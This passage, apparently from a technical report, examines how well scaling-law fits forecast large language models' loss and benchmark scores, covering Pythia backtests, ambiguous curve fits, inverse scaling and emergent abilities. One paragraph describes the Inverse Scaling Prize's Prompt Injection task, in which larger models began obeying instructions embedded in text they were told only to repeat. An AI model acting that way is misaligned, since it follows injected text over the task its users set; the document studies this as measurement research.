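The largest error in the logarithm may correspond to only 1.5 percentage points in the pass rate. GSM8K scores approach 100% at 10,000 attempts, so the worse result there may partly come from how the researchers measured error.

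Narrowing the gap from a hundredfold to tenfold would have made the trend fit hardly any more accurate, while widening it to a thousandfold would have made it clearly worse. But the point where the error levels off may be specific to Pythia. The standard curve that van Adrichem and colleagues fitted to Delphi's GSM8K scores failed across only a tenfold gap, while OpenAI judged its coding forecast accurate across a thousandfold one. Schaeffer and colleagues expect more controlled training runs to improve their results.

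### Separating model size from training text

Compute alone leaves out a lot about a Pythia checkpoint. The 70-million-parameter model at the end of its training has used about 1.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP. So has the 12-billion-parameter model after reading only 1.75 billion tokens. The first formula gives both the same pass rate, although one is a tiny model that has read a great deal and the other is a large model that has barely started. The second formula therefore has separate terms for parameters N and tokens D:

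−log(pass@k) = E + A / N^β + B / D^γ

This fits the checkpoints more closely than the compute formula, but it forecasts the target no better overall. It is slightly better for small k but not for large k. Its forecasts become reliable at about the same distance, when the largest visible checkpoint is within 2 to 2.5 orders of magnitude of the target. The fit is comparatively poor for the largest checkpoint, the one a forecaster cares about.

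Schaeffer and colleagues proved that if developers always divide their compute optimally between parameters and tokens, the second formula reduces to the first, with α = βγ / (β + γ) and the same E. With any other division, the model performs worse. Suppose β and γ are both 0.4, and a model has ten times the ideal number of parameters for its budget and a tenth of the ideal amount of text. The part of −log(pass@k) above E is then 1.46 times what it would be with the optimal division, and the model performs as if it had used only 15% of its compute. A scale gap measured in compute can therefore be misleading if the visible models and the target divide their compute differently.

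The proof also implies that E should be the same in both formulas, which provides a check on the fits. With one attempt, the fitted E was about 2 in the first formula and 3.87 in the second, which correspond to ceilings of 14% and 2%. Some disagreement is expected because Pythia's checkpoints don't follow the ideal division. But neither ceiling looks believable as a limit for language models in general, since the largest Delphi model gets 26% with about four times the target's compute.

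### Stable constants without better forecasts

The third formula does not use compute at all. Both benchmarks come with worked solutions, and the researchers calculated the probability that a model would produce each solution word for word. They averaged these probabilities and took the negative logarithm, here called G:

−log(pass@k) = E + K × G^κ

On GSM8K, the constants E, K and κ stayed close to their final values as the researchers removed larger checkpoints, even when the largest remaining checkpoint had around 100,000 times less compute than the target. The researchers take this as a sign that the formula is suitable for long-range forecasting, but its forecasts were about as accurate as those from the other two formulas, a little better for small k and a little worse for large k.

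Constants are stable if adding or removing models leaves the fitted curve in the same place, but the target can still lie off that curve. Suppose every fit gives −log(pass@k) = 0.1 × G, whatever the gap, and the target's G is 30. Every fit then forecasts 3.0, a pass rate of 5.0%. If the true value is 3.33, a pass rate of 3.6%, every fit underestimates −log(pass@k) by the same 10%. Unstable constants can also give a good forecast, because errors in two constants may offset each other.

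A more basic problem with calling this a forecast across five orders of magnitude is that the formula needs the target model's own G, which nobody can measure until the model exists. The formula converts one result from the target into another, much as the accuracy step for Llama 3 would if the forecaster already knew the model's true answer loss. Before training, a forecaster would have to extrapolate G from compute, and the exponent could then magnify any error in that estimate. If E is zero and κ is 2, an estimate of G that is 5% too high makes −log(pass@k) about 10% too high. The formula is still useful once a model exists, since scoring 128 worked solutions takes far less compute than two million attempts.

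The stability also seems to depend on the benchmark. On MATH, κ was stable over only about two orders of magnitude, compared with three for α in the compute formula. Schaeffer and colleagues say they do not know why. The checkpoints span only about five orders of magnitude in total, so the widest GSM8K fits must have used very few of them.

### Fewer models at wider gaps

That shortage affects the whole backtest. As in Apple's runs, a lower compute limit widened the gap but also took models out of the fit. The limits themselves show how quickly the better-trained models disappear:

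| Scale gap | Compute limit (FLOP) | Fully trained models under the limit, at most | Most text a 12-billion-parameter checkpoint could have read |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7.2 × 10²¹ | 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters | 100 billion tokens |
| 10 | 2.2 × 10²¹ | 14 million to 1 billion parameters | 30 billion tokens |
| 100 | 2.2 × 10²⁰ | 14 million and 70 million parameters | 3 billion tokens |
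| 1,000 | 2.2 × 10¹⁹ | None | 0.3 billion tokens |

At a thousandfold gap, the forecaster has fewer points, a narrower visible range and only partly trained models, so the backtest cannot show how much of the extra error came from distance. Distance probably caused some of it. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) shows with synthetic data that forecasts become less certain with distance even when the curve has the right shape.

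Including partly trained models can make a fit much less accurate. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* (Choshen, Zhang and Andreas, 2025) found that checkpoints from the first 10 billion tokens of training were often misleading when forecasting loss. In some families, including Pythia, leaving them out cut the error from over 15% to between 4% and 10%. Under the limit for a thousandfold gap, a checkpoint trained on 10 billion tokens can have at most 360 million parameters. Excluding earlier checkpoints would therefore leave even fewer models to work with at wide gaps.

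Narrow gaps can instead make forecasting too easy, because the visible checkpoints can include earlier versions of the target. At a threefold gap, a forecaster might see the 12-billion-parameter model a third of the way through its training. Choshen and colleagues found this much training to be roughly enough to estimate a model's final loss without any smaller models. Forecasting a model nobody has started training is much harder, so a tester should remove the target's own checkpoints at every gap.

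### Distance and error in other model families

Choshen and colleagues gathered training losses for 485 models from more than 40 families, fitted over 1,000 curves to them, and used each curve to forecast the loss of the largest model in a family. Forecasts were generally better when the models used for fitting were closer to the target in parameter count, but they describe the effect as "neither strong nor monotonic". In the GPT-3 family, the four smallest models were enough to forecast the loss of the largest to within 10%. The biggest of those four has 1.3 billion parameters and the target has 175 billion, a 134-fold gap. In Pythia, forecasts were still reliable across a 34-fold gap, and adding the 2.8-billion-parameter model to the fit made them worse.

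One reason for the weak effect is that these losses are noisy. Two runs of the same design can differ by up to 3.5% because they started from different random weights, and the best forecasts typically missed by about 4%. Loss errors grow slowly with the gap, as the first section showed, so noise of this size could easily hide the growth. Choshen and colleagues could not filter out the bad runs. They hid each visible model in turn to find the one the others predicted worst, but in 58% of cases leaving that model out gave the worst forecast of the target.

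They also tried forecasting from a single smaller model, taking the effect of model size from earlier research. Unlike in the Pythia backtest, this keeps the number of visible models at one while the gap changes. For the 175-billion-parameter model in Meta's older OPT family, the error grew steadily with distance, from 15% when forecasting from the 30-billion model to 25% from the 13-billion model and 37% from the next one down. (That last model is listed as 8.7 billion parameters in the text but 6.7 billion in the chart, which would make the three gaps about 6, 13 and 26.) However, OPT was the most conspicuous failure, and the size effect from earlier research may have been wrong for it, in which case the error would build up with every step away from the visible model. In the OLMo family, the same method forecast a 7-billion-parameter model from a 1-billion one to within 1%. At gaps of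 about six or seven, the error was therefore 15% for OPT and under 1% for OLMo.

A forecast that the target would do no better than the best visible model had an average error of 18% across families. The two wider OPT forecasts had larger errors, so a tester who used them as the control group would set a very low standard.

Choshen and colleagues then varied the number of models separately from their size. Adding models usually improved the forecast even when the new ones were no bigger, and the researchers suggest five as a safe number. In the Pythia backtest, then, some of the rise in error beyond a hundredfold gap probably came from having fewer checkpoints, although Choshen and colleagues studied forecasts of loss and the backtest used pass rates.

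A cleaner experiment would use the same number of visible models, spread over the same range of compute, at every gap. *ScAn-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for extrapolation methods, does not settle how error grows with the gap because it tests only loss and fixes the gap at 20-fold. But the Pythia checkpoints would allow a reasonable version of the experiment. A researcher could use ten checkpoints spanning a hundredfold range of compute in each fit, choosing sets with progressively less compute to widen the gap from tenfold to nearly a thousandfold. They could then repeat the test with the 2.8-billion and 6.9-billion models as targets, over the gaps those models allow.

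## When many curves fit the small models equally well

Very different curves may fit the visible models about equally well, so even a careful forecaster with plenty of visible models can be badly wrong across a wide gap. In *Ambiguous Fits*, published in October 2026, Bruno Mlodozeniec of the University of Cambridge and Spencer Frei of Google DeepMind measured how much the forecasts from such curves can differ.

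An invented example shows how the problem arises. The visible models span a hundredfold range of compute, and the target is 300 times larger than the biggest of them, much as in Delphi. One curve has a high floor and falls towards it quickly, and the other has a lower floor and falls more slowly:

| Compute, relative to the smallest visible model | Loss with a floor of 1.90 and an exponent of −0.15 | Loss with a floor of 1.56 and an exponent of −0.12 |
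|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.780 | 3.772 |
| 10 | 3.231 | 3.239 |
| 100 | 2.842 | 2.834 |
| 30,000 (target) | 2.300 | 2.204 |

The curves differ by at most 0.008 nats at the visible models. That is about 0.3% of the loss, and ordinary variation between training runs could hide it. At the target, they differ by 0.096 nats, 12 times as much.

### How the usual method settles on one curve

Mlodozeniec and Frei studied the Chinchilla form, which gives the loss of a model with N parameters trained on D tokens:

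L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

The forecaster has to estimate all five constants. The usual method is to start from a grid of guesses, adjust each guess until no small change improves the fit, and keep the result with the lowest fitting error. The fitting error is an average penalty for the differences between the logarithms of the predicted and measured losses.

Fitting a curve from a grid of starting guesses may miss the best fit, and adding more guesses doesn't always help. On Llama 3's small models, a grid of 32 guesses led to a better fit than a grid of 3,125. The method also returns only one curve, so the forecaster can't see when a very different curve fits almost as well.

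Mlodozeniec and Frei therefore looked at the whole set of near-optimal fits. This contains every choice of constants θ for which

fitting error(θ) ≤ lowest possible fitting error + ε

where ε is a small tolerance. Statisticians call the existence of many different but similarly good fits the Rashomon effect, after a film whose witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same events.

### Bounding every forecast in the set

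There are infinitely many combinations of constants, so the researchers rule them out in boxes, where a box is a range of values for each constant. They first rewrite the formula so that raising any constant can only raise the predicted loss of a visible model. The lowest values in a box then give its lowest curve, the highest values give its highest, and every other curve in the box lies between them.

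Suppose a visible model has a loss of 3.0 nats and the lowest curve in a box predicts 3.2. Every curve in the box is then off by at least 0.2 for that model. Combining these minimum errors across all the visible models gives a lower bound on the fitting error of any curve in the box. If that bound is too high for the box to contain a near-optimal fit, the search discards the box. Otherwise it cuts the box in half and checks each half.

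To find the highest forecast, the search always picks the box of constants whose top curve predicts the highest loss for the target. It stops when every fit in that box is certain to be near-optimal, within a slightly looser tolerance. The same procedure in reverse finds the lowest forecast. The two results form a band guaranteed to contain every near-optimal forecast, provided the constants lie within the ranges the researchers set at the start.

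The search found each end of the band in less than a minute when the curve had three constants, but it was too slow to use with five constants and a tight tolerance. For real models, the researchers used an ordinary search instead, which can find extreme forecasts but can't prove that no others are more extreme.

### Differences of 14 to 146 times

They applied the ordinary search to four published sets of runs, from Chinchilla, Llama 3, Delphi and Apple. The sets ranged in size from Delphi's 81 runs to Apple's 149, which spanned a 36,000-fold range of compute. For each set, they made a standard fit from 3,125 guesses. Then, among fits that were at least as good, they looked for the ones that gave the highest and lowest losses at 300 times the largest run's compute.

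The compute implied for a given loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146 between the extreme fits. A developer using one curve might therefore plan a training run with 14 times as much compute as a developer using the other, even though both curves fit the same small models at least as well as the standard method's curve.

Part of this spread arises because the researchers compared the alternatives with the standard fits rather than the best ones. The standard fits' errors were between 2% and 180% above the lowest possible, so comparing with the best fit would have ruled out some of the alternatives.

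A synthetic example removes that complication. The researchers generated ten losses across four orders of magnitude of compute, added 2% noise, and fitted a curve with three constants. Two fits were both within 1% of the lowest possible fitting error, but at 300 times the largest data point, their implied compute differed by a factor of 74.6. The researchers had designed the data to allow this, so the example shows that the ambiguity can remain even with good optimisation, but it does not show how often the fits differ this much.

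### How Delphi's forecast could still be accurate

Delphi's target used almost exactly 300 times the compute of the largest visible run, and Marin Community's registered forecast was within 0.2% of the target's loss. A forecast this close in loss can still leave a large ambiguity in compute, partly because the loss curve is nearly flat at that scale. According to *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, halving the reducible loss takes 2^(1/α) times as much compute, where α is the size of the exponent. With an exponent of −0.15, that is about 100 times as much.

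On the first curve in the invented example, the target has a loss of 2.30 nats, of which 0.40 is reducible. Small improvements on that loss would take a lot of compute:

| Improvement in loss | Share of the target's loss | Extra compute needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 nats | 0.2% | 1.09 times |
| 0.05 nats | 2.2% | 2.4 times |
| 0.13 nats | 5.7% | 14 times |
| 0.21 nats | 9.1% | 143 times |

The smallest visible model is on a steeper part of the curve, so improving its loss by 0.13 nats would take only 1.6 times the compute. A forecast that looks quite good when measured in loss can therefore look terrible when measured in compute.

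The flat curve only partly explains the accuracy of Marin's forecast. In this example, a 14-fold difference in compute still changes the loss by nearly 6%, almost 30 times Marin's error. Some curves that fitted Delphi's small models well must have given much worse forecasts than Marin's, as the Chinchilla curve in *Meta Models* did. Marin extended the best loss at each compute budget, which may have left less room for ambiguity, but one accurate forecast does not show that the small models' results were enough to rule out the other curves.

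The choice of curve also affects the skill score, which divides a forecaster's error by the trend fit's error. Suppose the target's true loss is 2.29 and a forecaster predicts 2.26, an error of 0.03. The forecaster's skill score would be 0.65 if the tester's software had settled on the second curve in the first table, but −2 if it had settled on the first. Which curve the software settles on may depend only on the grid of starting guesses.

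A tester can reduce this problem by publishing the single trend fit along with the range of forecasts from curves that fit the small models almost as well. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) similarly argues that a single forecast without a measure of uncertainty is too risky a basis for developers' expensive decisions. If an informed forecast falls inside the range, the tester would need several targets to tell whether the forecaster understood something or happened to favour a better curve.

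### Very small models and poor tuning

When the small models' results are noisy, more curves fit them equally well. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) traced much of this noise to hyperparameters, the settings that developers choose before training, such as the learning rate and the number of examples processed at each step. Earlier researchers had found scaling laws unreliable when fitted to models with fewer than about 100 million parameters. Lourie and colleagues found that the laws hold for models with as few as 4 million parameters, but only if the models are very well tuned.

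They fitted a curve to models with between 4 and 34 million parameters and used it to forecast larger ones, up to 268 million. At each size they tried random combinations of seven settings and kept the best results. With 4 combinations per size they saw no trend, and with 16 the results were too noisy to fit. With 64 the trend was clear but forecast the larger models poorly, and the forecasts became accurate only with 256. Running that many combinations takes less computing than it sounds, since a 4-million-parameter model trains in under an hour on one graphics processor.

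Small models need this much searching because good settings are rarer for them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the combinations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. The number of settings that matter independently also falls as models grow, eventually to one. In the researchers' theory, which ignores random variation between runs, a search that needs 14 attempts when one setting matters needs 100 when two do and about 860 when three do.

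With thorough tuning, the forecast for the 268-million-parameter model, which used roughly 64 times as much compute as the largest model in the fit, had a typical error of about 0.0045 bits per character. Forecasts further out became unreliable. When Lourie and colleagues fitted separate curves to independent samples, each with 128 runs at every size, the curves agreed near the data but spread apart further out because their estimates of the irreducible loss varied widely.

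Choosing between curves that fit equally well can reverse a practical conclusion. The researchers compared two designs that differ in whether the network rescales its internal signals before each processing block (pre-norm) or after it (post-norm). Pre-norm did better over the sizes they tested. Curves fitted with a separate floor for each design predicted that post-norm would eventually overtake it, but when both designs shared one floor, pre-norm stayed ahead. A forecaster could therefore use a reasonable fit to defend either design as the better one at a much larger scale.

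### How noise grows with distance

If the forecaster knows the floor, the effect of noise is easy to calculate. The logarithm of the reducible loss then follows a straight line when plotted against u, the logarithm of compute. Lourie and colleagues use a standard result from regression, which says that the line's forecast at a target u* is a weighted sum of the visible models' measurements. With K visible models, the weight on model j is

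h_j = 1/K + (u* − ū)(u_j − ū) / S

where ū is the average of the visible models' u values and S is the sum of their squared distances from that average.

If five visible models each have ten times the compute of the one before, and the target has a thousand times the compute of the largest, the weights from smallest to largest are −0.8, −0.3, 0.2, 0.7 and 1.2. If the largest visible model's measured reducible loss is 1% too high, the forecast will be about 1.2% too high. The same error in the smallest model makes the forecast about 0.8% too low, because it makes the fitted line slope down more steeply.

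The negative weights mean that poor tuning can bias a forecast. Poor tuning raises a model's loss above what that size can achieve, and it tends to affect the smallest models most. If it makes the smallest model's reducible loss 5% too high, the forecast for the target will be about 4% too low, so the target will seem more promising than it is. Training more copies of the small model with the same bad settings won't remove the bias.

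Random noise works differently, because errors in separate models partly cancel. If each measurement has independent noise with standard deviation σ, the variance of the forecast is σ² times the sum of the squared weights, which simplifies to give

standard error = σ × √(1/K + (u* − ū)² / S)

For five models one order of magnitude apart, S is 4 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 4 = 10. The largest model is two orders above the average, so a target that is g orders beyond it is g + 2 orders from the average. The standard error is then σ × √(1/5 + (g + 2)²/10). The middle column of the table gives the results. In the last column, the target stays the same and the tester widens the gap by removing the largest visible models:

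| Scale gap, in orders of magnitude | Five visible models at every gap | Largest visible models removed to widen the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.05σ | 1.05σ (five models left) |
| 2 | 1.34σ | 1.64σ (four left) |
| 3 | 1.64σ | 2.89σ (three left) |
| 4 | 1.95σ | 6.40σ (two left) |

With 1% noise in the reducible loss, a line fitted to five models has a standard error of about 1.6% at a thousandfold gap. The target run is noisy too, so the forecast and the result typically differ by about 1.9%.

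Widening the gap from tenfold to ten-thousandfold less than doubles the error in the middle column but increases it sixfold in the last. Most backtests resemble the last column, including the one Schaeffer and colleagues ran on Pythia. The formula doesn't apply exactly to their pass rates, but it suggests that a tester who kept the visible models equally good at every gap would have seen a slower decline.

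### Visible range

When the visible models are evenly spaced, the gap affects the formula only through its ratio to the visible range, with both measured in orders of magnitude. Halving the visible range therefore raises the standard error as much as doubling the gap. GPT-4's loss forecast crossed a gap of at least four orders of magnitude using models that spanned about six, while Delphi's crossed 2.5 using models that spanned two. If both had used seven evenly spaced levels of compute, the standard error would be about 1.4σ for GPT-4 and 2.0σ for Delphi, even though GPT-4's gap was much wider.

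The visible range also matters more than the number of models. At a thousandfold gap, the error is 2.57σ with five models spread over two orders of magnitude and 1.86σ with three models spread over four. This supports the advice from Lourie and colleagues to use a few well-separated sizes instead of many similar ones. Because the difficulty of a thousandfold gap depends heavily on the visible range, the number of models and the noise, testers should report all three along with the gap. Repeated runs at one or two sizes would give an estimate of the noise.

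A wide range of compute is still not enough if every visible model has the same ratio of training tokens to parameters. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) shows why. If the exponents α and β in the Chinchilla form are equal and D is always k times N, the two terms merge into one:

A / N^α + B / D^α = (A + B / k^α) / N^α

The data then determine only the total in brackets. Suppose α is 0.3 and all the visible models have 20 tokens per parameter. Setting both A and B to 400 gives the same losses as setting A to 200 and B to about 891. For a target with 200 tokens per parameter, the second pair predicts a reducible loss 21% lower than the first. Adding more models at the original ratio would not show which pair is right. Delphi and Apple both varied the ratio, but a tester whose visible models come from a series with a fixed ratio should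 choose a target with that ratio too.

### When the curve has the wrong form

All these standard errors assume that the forecaster knows the floor and has the right kind of curve, so they are closer to a minimum than to a realistic estimate. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *Conformalized Scaling Laws* (2026), simulated data resembling Pythia's and calculated ordinary 95% intervals for scales beyond the fitted range. The intervals contained all the held-out results in only 61% of cases. Some shortfall from 95% is normal when several results must all fall inside their intervals, but 61% is low enough to suggest the intervals were much too narrow.

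The synthetic example from Mlodozeniec and Frei shows how this can happen even after an exhaustive search. The true curve has no floor. It falls steeply, bends once, then keeps falling more slowly. The fitted form has no bend, so it can imitate the slowdown only by adding a floor, which makes it level off too early. At 300 times the largest data point, every near-optimal fit predicts a loss between 0.12 and 0.24. The search bounded this range correctly for the fitted form, but the true curve has a different form and gives a loss of about 0.045.

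Changing the form can improve real forecasts too. *Skaling* (2026) adds one constant to the Chinchilla form, an exponent that links the effects of parameters and training text. On 112 expensive runs held out of the fit, this reduced the average error to 0.6%, about a quarter of the Chinchilla form's. A forecaster who knows why one form should suit a model family better than another could gain a similar advantage, which would be easier to see with a wide gap.

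Bukkapatnam and Karuturi suggest that forecasters who can't tell which functional form is right set aside some of the visible runs, measure how badly the curve misses them, and widen the intervals to match. In their simulation, 90% intervals contained the true value 89.7% of the time. But misses at scales close to the visible models may be much smaller than misses far away, as they were for Delphi in *Meta Models*, and the intervals would then be too narrow for the target.

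## Behaviour that reverses or appears suddenly after a small increase in scale

A trend fit can fail across even a small gap if the behaviour changes direction just beyond the largest model used in the fit. In 2022, Google tested a larger model on several tasks that models had been getting worse at as they grew. The model was trained with about 4.5 times as much compute as any previously tested on those tasks, and on some of them the decline reversed.

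### The Inverse Scaling Prize

The tasks came from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest that McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) describe in *Inverse Scaling*. Inverse scaling means that a model's performance on a task gets worse as its loss improves. It can happen because a low loss requires only good imitation of human text. A large model trained on many copies of the saying "absence makes the heart grow fonder" may end it with "fonder" even when the user asks for it to end in "heavy".

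Entrants submitted at least 300 questions, along with results from GPT-3 models of several sizes. The organisers then tried the questions on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind, so that nobody could win by finding a quirk of GPT-3. They also paid people to answer a sample from each winning task, and these people agreed with the intended answers at least 98% of the time. Without that check, an entrant could have produced inverse scaling by swapping the right and wrong answers in an ordinary quiz. Of 99 submissions, 11 won third prizes. The organisers awarded no first or second prizes, partly because many tasks did not show convincingly that the failures would matter in real use.

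One winner, Hindsight Neglect, consists of questions about whether someone was right to take a bet. In one question, David has a 94% chance of losing $50 and a 6% chance of earning $5. He plays and earns $5. The correct answer is that he made a bad decision, because he would lose $46.70 on average. Before the question, the prompt gives ten solved examples in which every good bet wins and every bad bet loses. A model could get all the examples right by looking only at the outcome, but that shortcut gives the wrong answer about David. Small models scored around 50%, which is chance, and accuracy dropped below that at about 10²² FLOP.

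### Reversals across less than tenfold

In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested Google's PaLM models on the 11 tasks. The largest was trained with 2.53 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 4.5 times the 5.63 × 10²³ used for Chinchilla, which had the most training compute of any model in the contest. The paper rounds this ratio to five. On six tasks, scores fell and then rose again with scale, making a U shape. They still fell with scale on four tasks and rose at every size on one.

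The 4.5-fold figure compares models from different families. Within PaLM, the second-largest model used 2.9 × 10²³ FLOP, so the scale gap was 8.7. The paper gives the score at every size, which makes a simple backtest possible. The last column below extends a straight line through the scores of the 8- and 62-billion-parameter models, plotted against the logarithm of compute:

| Accuracy on the U-shaped tasks, in % | 1B | 8B | 62B | 540B (target) | Line's forecast for the target |
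|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sig Figs (rounding numbers) | 40.8 | 37.8 | 26.8 | 59.9 | 15.2 |
| Negation QA (questions with "not" added) | 43.7 | 46.3 | 29.0 | 40.0 | 10.8 |
| Memo Trap (changing a famous phrase) | 54.6 | 33.5 | 31.0 | 40.2 | 28.4 |
| Hindsight Neglect | 46.7 | 20.0 | 44.8 | 88.3 | 70.9 |
| Modus Tollens (a rule of logic) | 100.0 | 0.0 | 57.7 | 76.0 | 100 (capped) |
| Resisting Correction (copying a sentence, errors included) | 92.6 | 72.8 | 76.7 | 82.7 | 80.8 |

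On the first three tasks, the line slopes the wrong way and its forecasts are 12 to 45 points too low. On the other three, including Hindsight Neglect, scores had already started to recover by 62 billion parameters, so a forecaster who could see that model's scores would have got the direction right. A line through two points is a crude trend fit, but three visible models are too few to fit anything much better.

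The label "U-shaped" also overstates the recovery, since the largest PaLM model still did worse than the smallest on four of the six tasks. With only four model sizes, one wrong score can change a task's label. An early version of the paper counted one too few U-shaped tasks because Wei had accidentally swapped two of the 62-billion-parameter scores.

OpenAI found an even sharper reversal on Hindsight Neglect. Accuracy fell across three sizes of GPT-3 and then GPT-3.5, but GPT-4 scored 100%, according to McKenzie and colleagues. The scale gap is unknown, and they were unsure whether GPT-4 belongs to the same series as the earlier models. GPT-4 also improved on some of the other tasks, but it did worse than every GPT-3 model on Memo Trap.

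Performance can also improve with scale and then decline. In the Prompt Injection task, the model has to repeat or capitalise sentences and ignore any instructions inside them, such as an order to list the seven dwarves instead. Models got better at this up to about 10²¹ FLOP, as they learned to follow the examples. Larger models did worse because they began to obey the inserted instructions.

Declining tasks make the trend fit look bad, but a forecaster can still predict many of them correctly without understanding them. Someone who assumed that bigger models do better at everything would have predicted improvement on all 11 tasks and, by Wei and colleagues' labels, been right about seven, without knowing why any score had fallen. To catch this, the tester needs to include tasks on which scores keep falling, and should ask for the size of the change as well as its direction.

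### The distractor explanation

Wei and colleagues suggested that each task contains an easier "distractor task" that leads to the wrong answer. Small models can do neither task, so they guess. Medium-sized models can do the distractor task, which pushes their scores below chance. Large models can do the intended task, and their scores recover. In Hindsight Neglect, the distractor task is to check whether the bet paid off, and the intended task is to work out its average return.

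The researchers called this hypothesis speculative and did not test it. *Beyond Positive Scaling* (Zhang, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2023) tested a version of it, using questions such as what a child does *not* want. It measured separately how well models answered the original question and how well they told it apart from its negated version. As models grew, the first skill improved roughly in a straight line, while the second stayed low and then rose suddenly.

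A simplified formula shows how these two trends produce a U-shape. Let q be the share of original questions that a model gets right, and n the share of cases in which it takes the "not" into account. With two options per question, and if the skills are independent, the score on negated questions is

Score = nq + (1 − n)(1 − q) = ½ + ½(2n − 1)(2q − 1)

When n is zero, the score is 1 − q, so a model that knows more scores lower. If q rises from 50% to 70%, the score falls from 50% to 30%. Once n passes 50%, knowing more raises the score. When q and n are both 90%, the score is 82%.

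Measuring n separately could also give forecasters an early warning. If q rises from 70% to 80% while n rises from 0 to 10%, the score given by the formula still falls, from 30% to 26%. A trend fitted to the score would show only a continuing decline, but the measurements of n would show that the second skill has begun to appear. It is still hard to predict when the score will turn, because n itself rises suddenly. If n is near zero in all the visible models, measuring it does little to help predict when it will rise.

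Zhang and colleagues used the two skills to explain results they already had, and did not forecast a held-out model's results. McKenzie and colleagues also gave the distractor explanation after the PaLM results were out, and said that nobody knew how to predict the scale at which performance on a given task would reverse.

The likely cause of a failure may still help predict whether performance recovers at larger scale. McKenzie and colleagues sorted the 11 tasks by likely cause. They thought a later recovery made sense for six, the four with distractor tasks and the two with misleading examples in the prompt. They found the other five harder to predict, because those failures come from memorised text or imitated human mistakes. The largest PaLM model beat the smallest on only three tasks, all among the six. This evidence is weak, because the pattern would occur by chance about 12% of the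 time and the researchers already knew the results when they sorted the tasks.

A forecaster could also have given the smaller models extra help to predict what larger models would do without it. When Wei and colleagues added one example of step-by-step reasoning to the Hindsight Neglect prompt, the 62-billion-parameter model scored 90.8%, close to the 88.3% that the largest model scored without the example. But the same method would have failed badly on other tasks, and a forecaster would have struggled to tell beforehand that it would work on Hindsight Neglect. On Memo Trap, the 62-billion-parameter model scored 90.4% with help, while the largest model scored 40.2% without it. On Sig Figs, the corresponding scores were 14.2% and 59.9%.

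### Sudden gains and the choice of metric

A trend fit also forecasts poorly when scores stay at chance and then climb quickly. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. They concluded that nobody could predict such abilities just by extrapolating from smaller models' results.

Rylan Schaeffer and two co-authors replied in 2023 that the suddenness may come from the metric. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises their argument that all-or-nothing scores such as exact match can jump while the underlying probabilities improve smoothly. As in the derivation by Hu and colleagues, steady improvements on each token multiply into a much larger one for the complete answer. Where the metric fully explains the jump, a forecaster can extend the smooth measure and convert it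 back into a score, as Meta did for Llama 3, so a good trend fit can predict the jump.

Some sudden jumps remain even with a different metric. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, still found that improvement began suddenly on MMLU and CommonsenseQA (a set of everyday-knowledge questions) when they used the probability of the correct answer instead of accuracy. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, also disputes the claim that better metrics removed the jumps, citing modular arithmetic and some translation tasks.

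A smooth metric can also improve when ability does not. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) gives an example using the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in a model's probabilities, so lower is better. On questions with four options, a model that always puts 100% on the same option has an average Brier score of 1.5. One that puts 25% on every option scores 0.75, which is half as much, though neither model uses the question. A forecaster who extrapolated this improvement would be predicting how evenly models spread their probabilities when they guess.

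Wu and Lo (2024) offer a different reason for the flat stretch before a jump in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They tested 56 models and grouped each benchmark's questions by difficulty. On hard questions, performance first fell with scale and later rose. On easy ones, it rose, dipped and rose again. Early on, the two trends roughly cancelled, so the average hardly moved until performance on the easy questions began to rise again. One hard question asks which way heat "doesn't flow". The smaller models tended to favour an option that would be right without the negation, as expected under the distractor account.

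Wu and Lo turned this into a forecast by fitting separate curves to the easy and hard questions, using only models from before the jump, and averaging the two. On MMLU this predicted the rise, which an ordinary S-curve missed. On arithmetic the S-curve did reasonably well too, though it missed the acceleration. However, they located each jump by eye from the full set of results and chose curve shapes to match patterns they had already seen. The easy-question curve was a fifth-degree polynomial, which can swing wildly outside the range of its data, so the method would be risky across a wide gap even with all these choices fixed in advance.

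### Fine-tuning small models to find where an ability begins

Snell and colleagues came closer to a real forecast. They asked whether someone with only models that score at chance can predict when a larger one will do better. They fine-tuned the small models, training them further on examples of the task. Fine-tuning allows weaker models, with a higher loss, to start succeeding, and more examples raise that loss further. By measuring this shift for different numbers of examples, the researchers could estimate where the ability would begin with almost no examples.

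They described accuracy with a line that is flat and then bends upwards:

Accuracy = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

L is the model's loss, B is the score before the ability appears, A is the rate of improvement afterwards, and E is the loss at which the ability begins. E depends on the number of fine-tuning examples D:

E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C

The researchers fitted all the constants together, then set D to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt. If α is 1, k is 0.05 and C is 1.70, the ability begins at a loss of 2.13 with 5,000 fine-tuning examples and 2.01 with 500. With five examples, the formula gives a loss of 1.78, which is the forecast for models without fine-tuning. This forecast extrapolates by a factor of 100 in the number of examples, from 500 to five, which may be much further than it extrapolates in compute.

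They tested the formula on saved versions of OpenLLaMA, an open model series, fitting it to the 3-billion-parameter model and keeping the 7- and 13-billion ones to check the predictions. On all four benchmarks, the predicted starting point was within 0.1 nats of the true one, which was their standard for success. They then removed the later versions of the 3-billion model to see how early they could have made the forecast.

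The forecasts reached about fourfold on two benchmarks and twofold on the others. Whether this is impressive depends on the baseline. A curve fitted to scores at the chance floor gives no starting point at all, but a forecaster could always guess that the ability will appear just beyond the largest visible model. The last column estimates how far off that guess would be, assuming that the reducible loss is 0.8 nats where the ability begins and falls with an exponent of −0.15:

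| Benchmark | Largest gap with a successful forecast | Error of the simple guess |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 4.3 | 0.20 nats |
| GSM8K | 3.9 | 0.18 nats |
| CoLA (judging grammar) | 2.3 | 0.11 nats |
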